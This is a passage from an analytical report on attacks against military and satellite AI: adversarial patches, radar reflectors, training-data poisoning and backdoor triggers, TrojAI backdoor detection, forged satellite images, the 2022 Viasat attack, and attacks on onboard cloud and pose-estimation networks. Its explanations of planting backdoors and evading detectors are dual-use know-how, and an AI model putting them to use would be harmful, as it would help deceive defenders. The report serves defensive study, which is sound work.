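The prints in the desert were far smaller than the patterns the program had designed. One of these patterns was 160 pixels wide, in satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. On that scale it was

160 × 0.3 metres = 48 metres

wide, while the paper print was 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. The drone flew much lower than a satellite, which made up for some of the difference. If its camera had a field of view of 75 degrees, each pixel covered about 10 centimetres from 122 metres up, and the print was about 12 pixels wide instead of 160. Du and colleagues, by contrast, pasted their patterns into the training images at roughly the size the prints would have in the scene.

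Averaging over random changes is supposed to protect a pattern against such differences, but Hartnett and colleagues used it for only one pattern. They varied that pattern's size between half and double, which did not noticeably help, and a factor of two would not have been enough to cover the gap.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues | Woo and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 and 60 metres | Mostly 122 metres | No independent filming |
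| Detector | YOLOv3 | Four versions of Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box | White-box in software, white-box and black-box outdoors | White-box |
| Purpose of the pattern | Hide the car | Cause false detections and distract from real objects | Hide the car |
| Measure | Ratio of scores with and without the print | Visible changes in what the detector marked | Drop in score and average precision |
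| Main limits | Three cars, scenes known in advance, no random prints outdoors | Large mismatch in size, little averaging, partly judged by eye | Software only |

The different measures also make the results look further apart than they are. Du and colleagues count a print that lowered a car's score from 0.9 to 0.67 as a partial success. In the desert test, the same drop would not have counted, because the detector would still have marked the vehicle.

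The size mismatch is a good explanation for the failure, but Hartnett and colleagues did not repeat the flight with a corrected pattern, so it remains a hypothesis. They suspect that even with far greater resources, it would be very difficult to make a pattern that works in a wide range of real conditions, though they do not rule out every physical attack. Together, the tests suggest that an attacker who knows the detector, the place and the height of the camera can hide some cars some of the time, but one who has to guess these things has little reason to expect success.

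### How much of a print a camera can see

Satellite images leave very little room for a pattern. xView, the satellite dataset that RAND used, has a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers

4.5 ÷ 0.3 = 15 by 1.8 ÷ 0.3 = 6 pixels

and a roof print like that of Du and colleagues covers about 4 by 3. Their program designed the pattern with 200 by 160 pixels. Each of the dozen satellite pixels would average more than 2,000 of these, leaving a few blocks of blended colour. Haze would reduce the contrast further. Such a print might still affect a detector, but mostly in the way that any coloured sheet would.

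Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but their camera was never more than 60 metres up. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a print covering even 24 by 17 pixels would have to measure about 7 by 5 metres, larger than the car.

From a drone 100 metres up, a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels captures 5 centimetres of ground per pixel (100 ÷ 2,000 metres), so the roof print covers 24 by 17 pixels. At 20 metres it covers 119 by 84, enough to preserve much of the design. But low-flying drones are not always that close, and the Hornet strike drone locks on from 300 to 500 metres away. With the same lens, and ignoring the slanted view, the print would cover about 8 by 6 pixels at 300 metres and 5 by 3 at 500. That is not much more than in the satellite image, though a longer lens would show more of the print.

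Satellites are easier to fool than drones in one respect. A satellite's orbit is predictable, so an attacker knows roughly how large a vehicle will appear when the satellite passes overhead. In a drone's camera, the vehicle's size changes constantly as the drone approaches, so a pattern that fools the AI at 100 metres may fail at 50.

### Aircraft and the ground around them

Aircraft suit this kind of attack better than cars because they are larger. A 40-metre airliner is 133 pixels long in an image with 30-centimetre pixels, which leaves room for a pattern that the camera can record. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) hid whole aircraft in software, using patches that were small compared with the plane. A single pattern worked on different types of plane, and random patches of similar size had much less effect. They had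 not tested printed patches on real aircraft.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) at Northwestern Polytechnical University in China compared patches on and beside aircraft, testing ten detectors in software. They counted only aircraft that a detector had found in the original images, so average precision started at 100%. White-box patches on the aircraft cut it to 6% for YOLOv2, an old detector, but only to 74% for Swin Transformer, one of the newest. Random patches left YOLOv2 at 94%. Patches beside the aircraft were less effective against YOLOv2 (21%) but more effective against Swin Transformer (58%).

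The following year, in *CBA*, the group (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tried to hide aircraft by placing them on printed backgrounds, leaving the aircraft themselves untouched. Detectors learn from whole images, so they can come to rely on the surroundings as well as the object. The team photographed 18 model aircraft, at 1:400 scale, on the prints. They recorded each detector's average score for the 18 aircraft, counting anything below 0.2 as a miss.

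In white-box tests, ten detectors missed every aircraft. Swin Transformer, which had been hard to fool in the software tests, had an average score of 0.998 without the printed background and 0.02 with it. The earlier patches were much less effective in the same photographs, where Swin Transformer averaged 0.87 with patches on the aircraft and 0.89 with patches beside them. The backgrounds' larger area does not fully explain the difference, because the earlier patches had little effect even at the same size and position as the backgrounds.

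The backgrounds also worked in black-box tests. The program designed one against a small detector, YOLOv5n, and it hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors. But the choice of substitute model matters. A background designed against YOLOv2 fooled that detector completely but had almost no effect on several newer ones.

Scale models make the task much easier than it would be on an airfield. The model of a 40-metre aircraft is 10 centimetres long and fits on a sheet of office paper. A full-size background would cover 40 by 40 metres of concrete. It would have to survive rain, tyres and jet exhaust, and the aircraft would have to stay on it. The team varied the lighting and viewing angle, but tabletop photographs do not reproduce a satellite's resolution limit or kilometres of haze.

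### Do the results apply to current detectors?

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, YOLOv3 from 2018, and the newest detector in the aircraft tests from about 2021. Woo and Lee still used YOLOv3 in 2026, partly because it gives a separate score for whether any object is present, which makes the effect of a patch easy to measure. They acknowledge that their findings may not apply to other designs. Recent detectors for aerial images differ in ways that could change how patches affect them. For example, some take in more of the surroundings, which may help them recognise a partly covered vehicle or may give a printed background more influence.

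In the aircraft tests, newer detectors generally withstood the 2022 patches better than YOLOv2 did, but the printed backgrounds of 2023 fooled several of them almost completely. A good result against one type of patch is therefore weak evidence that a detector will withstand another. Attackers have also improved their methods since the desert test. Woo and Lee cite 2024 work on making prints look more like the digital design and 2025 work on shrinking background patches while keeping them effective.

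The operators of a military detector, whatever its design, can also retrain it on new images, so a pattern designed to fool last month's version may not work on the new one. The owner of an aircraft painted with that pattern will not easily find out that it has stopped working.

### Reflectors instead of patterns

Some satellites take pictures with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which sends out microwave pulses as it moves and combines the echoes from successive positions into a detailed image. SAR works at night and through cloud and smoke. Ink and paint have little effect on the image because radar does not record colour.

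Attackers would instead use corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar signal back towards its source and appear as bright spots. A few of them on and around a tank could change its radar image enough for a neural network to mislabel it. A program would search for the best positions and orientations for the reflectors, much as it would search for the best colours for a printed patch.

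Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew which direction the radar would look from and could aim the reflectors at it. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption by averaging over many possible viewing angles and simulating how each reflector's echo changes with the angle. The white-box attack, run entirely in simulation, used four reflectors and fooled a recognition network called AConvNet in 69.1% of cases. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on radar recognition, so the evidence here is weaker than for printed patches on cars.

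The possibility is still worth taking seriously. People find radar images hard to interpret, so they depend more on software and are less likely to notice that something is wrong, which means an attacker has less need to hide the change. Labelled radar images are also scarce, partly because many military datasets are secret, and networks that learn from few examples tend to rely on accidental features of those examples. That may make them easier to fool, but it also means that fooling a network trained on public images doesn't reliably show that the same attack would work on a secret one.

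### When does a patch beat a tarpaulin or a net?

A tarpaulin or camouflage net can hide a vehicle from both people and software, and whoever uses it does not need to know which detector the enemy has. Hartnett and colleagues argue that adversarial patches are a serious threat only if they work at least about as well as such simple methods. They mention the standard example of a stop sign, where a carefully designed sticker may fool a self-driving car, but so may a bag over the sign.

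Woo and Lee's software tests suggest that simple covering can make a detector much less effective. A random pattern that covered much of the roof, as a tarpaulin would, cut average precision from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6%. Nearly three quarters of the reduction therefore required no knowledge of the detector. On aircraft, where patches cover a smaller share of the surface, random patterns had little effect and most of the reduction came from optimisation.

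That suggests patches are best suited to large objects. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) argue that traditional camouflage is impractical for aircraft and other large mobile equipment. A crew has to remove a net before take-off, but a painted pattern can stay on in flight. Adhikari and colleagues also considered their small patches more practical than nets.

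But a patch can itself be detected, revealing the object it is meant to hide. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) trained a second detector to look for the patches themselves. On satellite images, it scored 0.999 out of 1 at finding ten patterns from earlier studies, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Van Etten then designed 24 new patches for vehicles in drone images, some semi-transparent to be less conspicuous. They lowered the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector scored 0.68 at finding them. Most of the patches gave no net benefit against a defender who runs both detectors.

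The largest and most opaque patches hid vehicles best but were also the easiest to find. Two black-and-white patches mostly escaped detection, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12, probably because the patch detector had learned mainly from coloured ones. Van Etten's tests, all run in software, suggest that an unfamiliar style of patch could work until the defender has collected examples of it. Wise and Plested try to make patches harder to find by limiting how visible their colours are, but faint colours are also harder for a distant camera to record.

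A patch therefore makes most sense on a large object that has to stay uncovered, when software searches the images and nobody looks at the ones it rejects. An analyst who checks a known airfield every day will notice a brightly patterned aircraft whatever the detector reports. For a parked truck, a net is usually the safer choice. The field tests have not settled whether a patch works better than a cover, because neither Du and colleagues nor Hartnett and colleagues filmed a net or tarpaulin alongside their prints. The RAND team recommends that future studies test both.

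## Can training data be corrupted or satellite images forged?

Researchers have shown in software that altering part of the training data can plant a hidden fault in a network that analyzes satellite images. No military model is publicly known to have been poisoned this way, but forged satellite images have circulated widely in recent wars, mostly to deceive the public.

### Wrong labels and hidden marks

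One form of data poisoning makes a model less accurate in general. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 images of tanks, and someone picks 100 at random and relabels them as trucks. These 100 look no different from the rest, so the network learns that an object that looks like a tank is a tank nine times out of ten. Its confidence for a typical tank falls towards 0.9, and it misses some tanks that it would otherwise have barely recognised, because its confidence for them falls below the detection threshold. A developer can notice the loss of accuracy by testing the model on correctly labelled images.

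The other form is a backdoor, a hidden rule that activates only when a chosen mark, called the trigger, appears. To plant one, the attacker might add a white square to the 100 images before relabelling them. The tanks with squares are now the only mislabelled ones, so the network can fit the training data by learning that a tank with a square is a truck. Ordinary test images contain no squares, so the model passes its tests. *BadNets* (2017), an early study on handwritten digits, found that some of its network's filters had specialised in recognising the trigger.

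*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared the two forms on small images of digits and clothing. The backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of marked images in every test. Unlike wrong labels alone, they left accuracy on clean images nearly intact, with a loss of at most 3.3 percentage points.

### How many images does a backdoor take?

Brewer and colleagues were the first to plant backdoors in satellite image models, according to *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022). Their networks classified land use and road quality, and a visible white square triggered the backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) compared this square with a trigger that people can hardly see. The second trigger blends the coarse features of another picture into the whole image and leaves the fine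 detail unchanged.

They altered 30% of the training images in two public collections, AID and UC Merced. For AID, that meant

0.30 × 5,000 = 1,500 images

and for the smaller UC Merced collection 315 out of 1,050. The networks had to name the whole scene, such as "airport" or "harbour". One widely used network, ResNet18, gave these results:

| Collection | Trigger | Marked images misread | Accuracy on clean images, before and after |
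|---|---|---|---|
| AID | White square | 93.6% | 94.7% → 93.1% |
| AID | Hidden | 97.6% | 94.7% → 93.6% |
| UC Merced | White square | 45.1% | 95.7% → 83.7% |
| UC Merced | Hidden | 88.8% | 95.7% → 93.8% |

With the hidden trigger on AID, the network misclassified 4,878 of 5,000 marked test images. On the same images without the trigger, it made only 55 more mistakes than a network trained on clean data, a difference a developer could easily overlook. The square was much less effective on UC Merced, where it also lowered accuracy by 12 points. These success rates count any wrong label, so they don't measure how often an attacker would get a particular label.

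An attacker may need to alter far less than 30% of a collection. In *CIS-BA* (2025), a backdoor in an object detector reached its full effect once about 0.9% of the training images were poisoned. That would be 45 images in a collection the size of AID's training set, or 45,000 of the 5 million labelled frames on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform, compared with 1.5 million at 30%. But the images showed everyday scenes, and the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, so the figure may not apply to tanks seen from the air.

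Another drawback of the hidden trigger for an attacker is that it is a digital change, so someone has to alter the image file again when the model is in use. An attacker could instead lay a white square on the ground. The square in these tests was 25 pixels wide, or 7.5 metres at UC Merced's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel. Distance would blur it less than an adversarial patch, because it has no fine detail to lose.

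Dräger and colleagues did not try this with a real square. *BadDet+* (2026) cites Doan and colleagues, who found that backdoors trained with synthetic triggers often fail on physical objects such as traffic signs. Adding photographs of real triggers to the training data helped.

### Ways into the training data

*CBV* (2026), a study of vision-language models, assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model and publishes a poisoned image collection for others to download. The method changes only the images and leaves the labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the poisoning.

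Attackers can also plant a backdoor in a pre-trained model. Developers often take a network that someone else has trained on general images and train it further on their own images, and the backdoor may survive the further training. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the outside data and models it uses. Their work is the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm.

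A labelling contractor might be able to plant a backdoor without altering any images. *BadDet+* describes earlier backdoors triggered by ordinary objects, such as a basketball or a particular T-shirt. A labeller could create the same kind of backdoor by mislabelling every vehicle next to such an object. Having two people label each image independently would make this much harder.

When a military retrains a network on battlefield footage, the enemy can control what its own forces look like in the footage, but not how they are labeled. If the enemy's trucks always carried red tarpaulins and its tanks never did, the network might learn that a red tarpaulin means a truck. The enemy could then put red tarpaulins on its tanks. Reese and colleagues describe an accidental version of this, in which a model learns to associate cows with grass. To do it on purpose, the enemy would have to keep up the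 pattern for months across many units, without knowing whether the footage was being used for training.

Reese and colleagues call the threat real, but their example, a poisoned system for detecting computer intrusions, is hypothetical. The lack of known military cases is only slightly reassuring, since a dormant backdoor is hard to notice and an army that found one would have good reason to keep it secret.

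### Searching a finished model

An army that buys a model may never see its training data, so TrojAI looked for ways to detect backdoors in the model itself. According to NIST's *Round 13 Train Dataset*, NIST supplied 128 object detectors for one round of tests, trained on synthetic street scenes and aerial images, and half of the detectors had a backdoor.

The research teams used two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the network's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when similar models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that reliably produces a wrong answer. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, but it takes much more computing power.

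Trigger inversion, which searches for a small input change that makes a model err, can also raise suspicion about a model that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial patch is such a change, and it works on networks with clean training data. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans" and note that they make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. Methods that worked on images often failed on language. Removing a known backdoor completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem, so retraining from trusted data may be safer than trying to repair the model.

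### From generated landscapes to wartime fakes

Developers use artificial satellite images to supplement real training images, according to the Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025). These images become forgeries only when someone presents them as genuine.

People forged satellite images before generative AI. DW's *Fact check* (2026) mentions Russia's 2014 fake about the downed Malaysian airliner. In 2021, Bo Zhao of the University of Washington and colleagues showed that a neural network could invent convincing satellite images. *Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection* (2022) describes how the network learns what one city looks like from above, then applies that look to the base map of another place. Eckart reported for the university that Zhao wanted to "demystify the question of absolute reliability of satellite images" and encourage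 fact-checking.

Fakes also appeared during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*. The best-documented cases come from the 2026 Iran war, and most of them started from a real image. The Tehran Times, an Iranian state-linked newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. DW counted more than 950,000 views of the post. The pictures actually showed a US base in Bahrain, and the "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. In The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, researchers point out that the same row of cars was still in place in the "after" picture.

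Iran had attacked the base, and genuine satellite images showed damage, but not the damage shown in the fake. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the forgery that nothing had happened.

Other forgeries had different flaws:

- A picture of burning oil fields in Qatar still had the visible watermark of Google's Gemini in one corner.
- An account posing as the Chinese company MizarVision posted a refinery with many smoke plumes, all at nearly the same stage.
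- A picture of a bombed aircraft silhouette painted on the ground in Iran contained meaningless coordinates. The news agency AFP also found SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in it.
- Someone used AI to colour an image from the satellite company Vantor, although the original was in black and white, according to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*.

Forgers can also hide real sites in satellite images. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was covered with copied patches of forest on Yandex Maps. The repeated trees revealed the edit, and other providers' images showed the buildings. An altered map could affect a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, if its operators used that map.

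These cases probably make fakes look easier to spot than they are, because only exposed fakes are on record. Exposing them also depends on access to genuine images. During the war, Planet Labs extended its delay in releasing high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. These restrictions kept the images from helping with targeting but also removed the best way to check for fakes.

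On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, then withdrew it the next day after protests. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes how easily its reporters generated a picture of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. Matt Korda generated an image of a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one for the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). According to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026), Google stressed that generated images carried a watermark and never appeared in the main map. But Korda writes that researchers quickly disproved Google's assurance that users could check for the watermark, and that a casual viewer wouldn't try.

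Korda doesn't expect forged satellite images to start wars or influence targeting on their own, and worries more about panic and public opinion. That seems right for armies that receive images directly from their own satellites or a supplier. A forger would have to break into that supply to deceive them, but could reach the public by posting a picture online.

### Forgery detectors on unfamiliar images

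Software that detects forgeries works well on the kinds of images it was trained on. In *GDD*, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US tested how well it works on other kinds. They trained five detectors on real images from several sources and fakes from several generators. The two best were 99% accurate on new images of the same kinds, but their accuracy fell to 81% and 82% on images from unfamiliar sources and generators.

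The detector that scored 82% correctly identified 93% of the real images and 72% of the fakes. If an analyst ran it on 1,000 images, 10 of them fake, it would catch about 7 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 69 of the 990 real images, so about nine out of ten alarms would be false.

More training data did not necessarily help. A detector called AIDE, trained on the million images in RSFAKE-1M, was 98% accurate on that collection but only 68% accurate on Arndt and colleagues' images. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained detectors on about 134,000 images from two older collections and found that transformers, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image, were good at detecting unnatural changes in terrain. AIDE's drop in accuracy is one reason for caution about that finding. Another is that when Arndt and colleagues trained detectors on either of those older collections, average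 accuracy on other collections was only 60–64%.

All these figures are for entirely artificial images. The wartime fakes were mostly real images with false damage added, and finding the altered area is harder. Arndt and colleagues scored how well programs did this from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed pixels and false alarms. A program trained on an older collection of images scored 0.95 on that collection but 0.27 on theirs. Training on their collection raised the second score to 0.80, but objects copied from elsewhere in the same image remained difficult to detect.

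False alarms can become propaganda. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* describes coloured "heatmaps" that a user on X presented as proof that genuine photographs of a strike in Tehran were artificial. The photographs were taken on the ground, but the same tactic could discredit a real satellite image. *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* (anlen and Gregory, 2026) reports that people dismissed genuine evidence as AI during the same war.

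### Proving where an image came from

A satellite operator can let users check that an image is unchanged without searching it for signs of forgery. The usual tool is a hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Capella Space, which operates radar satellites, supplies hashes with every order, according to its *Digital signature digest file*. Customers recompute the hashes after downloading and compare them with the ones supplied.

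If attackers can replace both the image and the hash, the two will still match. A digital signature solves this problem because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The Traceability Service for Europe's Copernicus satellites therefore signs its records, according to ESA.

Satellite images go through several rounds of processing before anyone uses them, and each round changes the file's hash. SITH, a project described by ESA, aims to authenticate the data at every step from the original recording to the finished product. The industry coalition C2PA (2025) has published a general media standard for recording an image's origin and later changes, but adoption is voluntary.

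These records work best between an operator and a customer who checks them. A screenshot on social media is a new file, so it lacks the original's signature even if the picture is genuine. As long as most genuine images circulate without records, a missing record proves little. A valid record also doesn't guarantee that the scene was real, because a satellite photograph of a decoy tank would pass every check.

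## Can satellites, and the systems that identify them, be deceived?

Attackers have deceived satellite equipment on the ground in wartime, but not in orbit. In February 2022, tens of thousands of satellite modems carried out destructive commands that an intruder had sent through the operator's management network. Researchers have misled AI designed for spacecraft, but only in simulations and on stored or laboratory images.

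### Four places to insert something false

*Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2026) divides a satellite system into ground stations, radio links, spacecraft and user terminals. Ground stations send commands to the spacecraft and receive telemetry, which is data about the spacecraft's condition. User terminals include modems, satellite phones and navigation receivers.

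| Part | What an attacker could falsify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground stations and control centres | Commands, the telemetry that operators see, stored images | The 2022 intrusion into Viasat's management network |
| Radio links | Commands, broadcasts, navigation signals | Hijacked broadcasts, reported since the 1980s |
| Spacecraft | Sensor readings, images, software, AI models | Simulated attacks on spacecraft AI |
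| User terminals | Signals or settings that a modem or receiver accepts | False signals sent to modems in a researchers' demonstration |

Anyone with a suitable transmitter can send radio signals to a satellite overhead, so the satellite has to check where its commands come from. Encryption alone is not enough, because an attacker can record an encrypted command and send it again without being able to read it, and the satellite may carry it out a second time. One remedy is to number the commands so that the satellite can reject repeats. Peled and colleagues report that some satellites lack adequate encryption, authentication or protection against replays. The parts of a small satellite often share a data connection that doesn't verify senders, so one compromised part could send false messages to the others.

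Terminals are easier to reach than spacecraft. DEF CON's *Breaking the Beam* describes how researchers injected false signals into satellite modems from the ground. They believe they were the first to do this. Unlike the attack on Viasat, this one doesn't require breaking into the operator's network.

### The attack on Viasat

The American company Viasat sells broadband in Europe through a satellite called KA-SAT. An attack on this service began on 24 February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), several modems in Ukraine started sending floods of traffic at about 03:02 UTC, which made it hard for other modems to stay online.

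An intruder had also exploited a wrongly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets people connect to a private network from outside. The intruder used it to enter the management network, and from there reached the part that ran the service. The intruder then sent management commands to many home modems at once, overwriting data they needed to connect. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes.

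The deception concerned who was issuing the commands. The commands were valid and came from a trusted part of the network, so authenticating the radio signal would probably not have stopped them. Viasat found no evidence that the intruder had compromised the satellite or its ground infrastructure, though it evidently did not count the management network as part of that infrastructure.

Viasat's account later changed. In 2022, the company said it had no evidence that the intruder had used its normal software update process. It also said that a factory reset could fully restore the modems, though it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was often quicker. But in August 2023, its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said that the hackers had reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to install a wiper, a program that erases a device's memory. The Record reports that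 40,000 to 45,000 modems went offline and that thousands never worked again. The later account is probably more accurate, since Viasat had had more than a year to investigate.

Colaluca revealed a second attack, which flooded Viasat's systems with requests. According to CyberScoop, the attackers used detailed knowledge of the network to stop particular terminals from reconnecting.

It is less clear how much the attack hurt Ukraine's defence. CyberScoop reports that Kyiv relied on the network to command its troops, while Viasat states that the attack affected a consumer service but not the government users it managed directly. Both can be true if Ukrainian forces used ordinary subscriptions bought through distributors. The attack also made 5,800 wind turbines in Germany unreachable, according to Security Affairs' *EU condemns Russian cyber operations against Ukraine*.

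The EU blamed Russia in a declaration that Norway's foreign ministry reprinted as *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022). American and Ukrainian officials also blamed Russia. The public technical evidence supports the accusation but doesn't prove it. EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident* describes similarities between the wiper, AcidRain, and earlier malware widely attributed to the Russian hacking group Sandworm, but other programmers can imitate code.

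### Which parts do attackers target most?

Peled and colleagues collected more than 200 publicly reported incidents from 1962 to 2026. Radio links were the most frequent target, followed by ground systems, spacecraft and user terminals. Intrusions into ground systems have become more important in recent decades. The most common result was a loss of service, which jamming can cause without any deception.

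The number of known incidents has grown quickly. *SOK* (2020), an earlier survey, listed 113 since 1957, and Peled and colleagues found more than 80 from 2019 to 2026. But by their figures, the number of active satellites also rose from about 4,900 in 2019 to over 12,000 in 2025, so incidents could have increased even if the risk to each satellite had stayed the same.

The ranking also depends on which attacks become public and how the researchers count them. Thousands of people may notice jamming, while an operator can keep an intrusion secret. Peled and colleagues warn that their collection may overrepresent attacks on signals and on Western operators. They include some suspected attacks, and they count a wave of GPS spoofing over one region as a single incident, however many flights it affects.

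### Making clear ground look cloudy

Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time, so a satellite that transmits every photograph wastes much of its radio capacity. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (Du, Doan and colleagues, 2023) describes how ESA's demonstration satellite PhiSat-1 avoids this. An onboard neural network called CloudScout labels each image as cloudy or not cloudy, and the satellite discards the cloudy ones. Some later onboard detectors classify individual pixels or tiles instead of whole images. CloudScout can take up no more than 5 megabytes, so that operators can replace it by radio, and the paper warns that this limit may make CloudScout easier to fool.

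A wrong label does more damage on a satellite than in software on the ground, because the satellite may delete the mislabeled image before an analyst can check it.

In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) tested whether a painted pattern on the ground could cause such deletions. Most of them had also worked on the printed patterns for car roofs. The team built a copy of CloudScout from its published design and trained it on images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. The copy was 95% accurate on ordinary test images.

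The attack was white-box, and a program searched for the pattern with the lowest value of

−log(confidence in "cloudy") + a × distance from real paints + b × visible difference from the surroundings

where a and b set how much the last two terms count. The team had measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light, including light that people can't see. This matters because the detector uses near-infrared as well as blue and violet-blue light. Two paints can look alike to a person but reflect very different amounts of infrared, so a pattern can blend into a desert and still look like cloud to the network.

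The team pasted each pattern into 400 clear scenes that they had not used to design it:

| Pattern | Scenes still labelled clear |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any colours | 3% |
| Mixtures of real paints | 12% |
| Colours close to single real paints | 19% |
| The same, disguised as hills | 28% |
| The same, disguised as desert | 37% |

The first figure is 100% because the team used only scenes that the detector had already labelled clear. Even the least effective pattern in the table would have made the satellite discard 63% of those scenes.

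The pattern was 100 pixels wide, and each pixel covered 20 metres of ground, so it would measure

100 × 20 metres = 2 kilometres

on each side. That is less than 4% of the area in the image, yet it changed the label for the whole scene, about 10 by 10 kilometres. Smaller patterns worked much less well. Four patterns of half the width cover the same total area, but the detector still labelled 62% of scenes correctly when they were close together and 87% when they were scattered.

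The best defence was to give the detector all 13 of Sentinel-2's bands instead of three. It then labelled 96% of scenes correctly, even against a new pattern the team had designed to fool it. Doubling the size of the network helped far less. The larger versions labelled 25% or 38% of scenes correctly, depending on how the team enlarged the network. The 5-megabyte limit therefore seems to matter less than using only three bands.

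All these results come from stored images. Du and colleagues did not test the attack in orbit, because they did not control a satellite and could not afford to paint 4 square kilometres. They point out that some airports and solar farms are larger than that. But the paint would have to keep its infrared colours through dust, rain and snow, and radar satellites would still detect the site.

An operator could also expose the trick by transmitting a small random sample of the discarded images. If the satellite sends 1 in 20, the chance that all the images from 60 clear passes stay hidden is

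0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. A detector that works on pixels or tiles might also limit the damage, if the satellite deletes only the parts labelled cloudy. The pattern would then have to affect the part of the image that contains the site.

### Judging where another spacecraft is

A spacecraft that docks with or repairs another has to know the other's position and orientation, together called its pose. Traditional software looks for known features in the camera image, such as the corners of a solar panel, and works out which pose would make them appear where they do. A neural network can instead learn to estimate the pose directly from the image.

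Apparent size is one clue to distance:

distance = focal length × real width ÷ width in the image

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 4-metre panel that spans 100 pixels in its image is 40 metres away. If an altered image made the software measure 80 pixels instead, it would calculate a distance of 50 metres, and the spacecraft might brake too late. A neural network doesn't necessarily use this formula, but it can make the same kind of error.

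Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, with funding from ESA. They trained a network to estimate the relative position and orientation of the Jason-1 satellite from artificial images showing it 60 to 10 metres away. On unaltered images, its average errors were 0.49 metres and 0.68 degrees. They then altered the images with the pixel-by-pixel method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

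The team also ran a closed-loop simulation, in which the network's estimates steered a spacecraft to a point 10 metres from the satellite. They counted the attack as successful if the spacecraft missed this point by more than a metre. For each strength of attack, they altered 20 images in a row, starting at six different distances. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes of 0.3 per pixel made the spacecraft miss in all six cases, 0.1 in two, 0.05 in five and 0.01 in none. Oddly, changes of 0.05 caused more misses than changes of 0.1. The paper reports only one outcome per case, so these counts are a rough guide at best.

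The simulation may also exaggerate the danger. In the published equation, each step starts from the estimated position rather than the true one. If the team programmed it that way, an error of 5 metres in the estimate would move the simulated spacecraft 5 metres at once, which real thrusters could not do.

### How well does the detector work?

Wang and colleagues' defence monitors how the network reaches its answer, as well as the answer itself. For each image, a program estimates how much each of 1,000 internal features contributed to each of the network's nine output numbers. A second network, trained on normal and altered images, checks these contributions for unusual patterns.

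The team reports that this detector classified 99.21% of images correctly in simulation. They also photographed a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1 in a laboratory. They report an average accuracy of 96.29% on these photographs, although the five results in the paper's table average 97.8%. Accuracy was 100% for the three strongest alterations and 90.44% for the faintest.

It is unclear whether an undetected alteration could cause a real spacecraft to miss. The faintest alterations went undetected, but they never made the simulated spacecraft miss. However, faint changes affected position estimates more for the laboratory photographs than for the artificial images, and the team did not test those photographs in a closed loop.

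The accuracy figures combine missed attacks and false alarms. As with GPS spoofing detectors, even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. At the laboratory camera's 30 images a second, a 1% rate would produce one about every three seconds.

The detector also faced only the type of attack it had trained on, and the attacker did not try to evade it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found a way to correct the pose after an alarm or worked out how to carry out the attack physically. The attack as tested requires access to the images inside the spacecraft.

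### When the attacker is already on board

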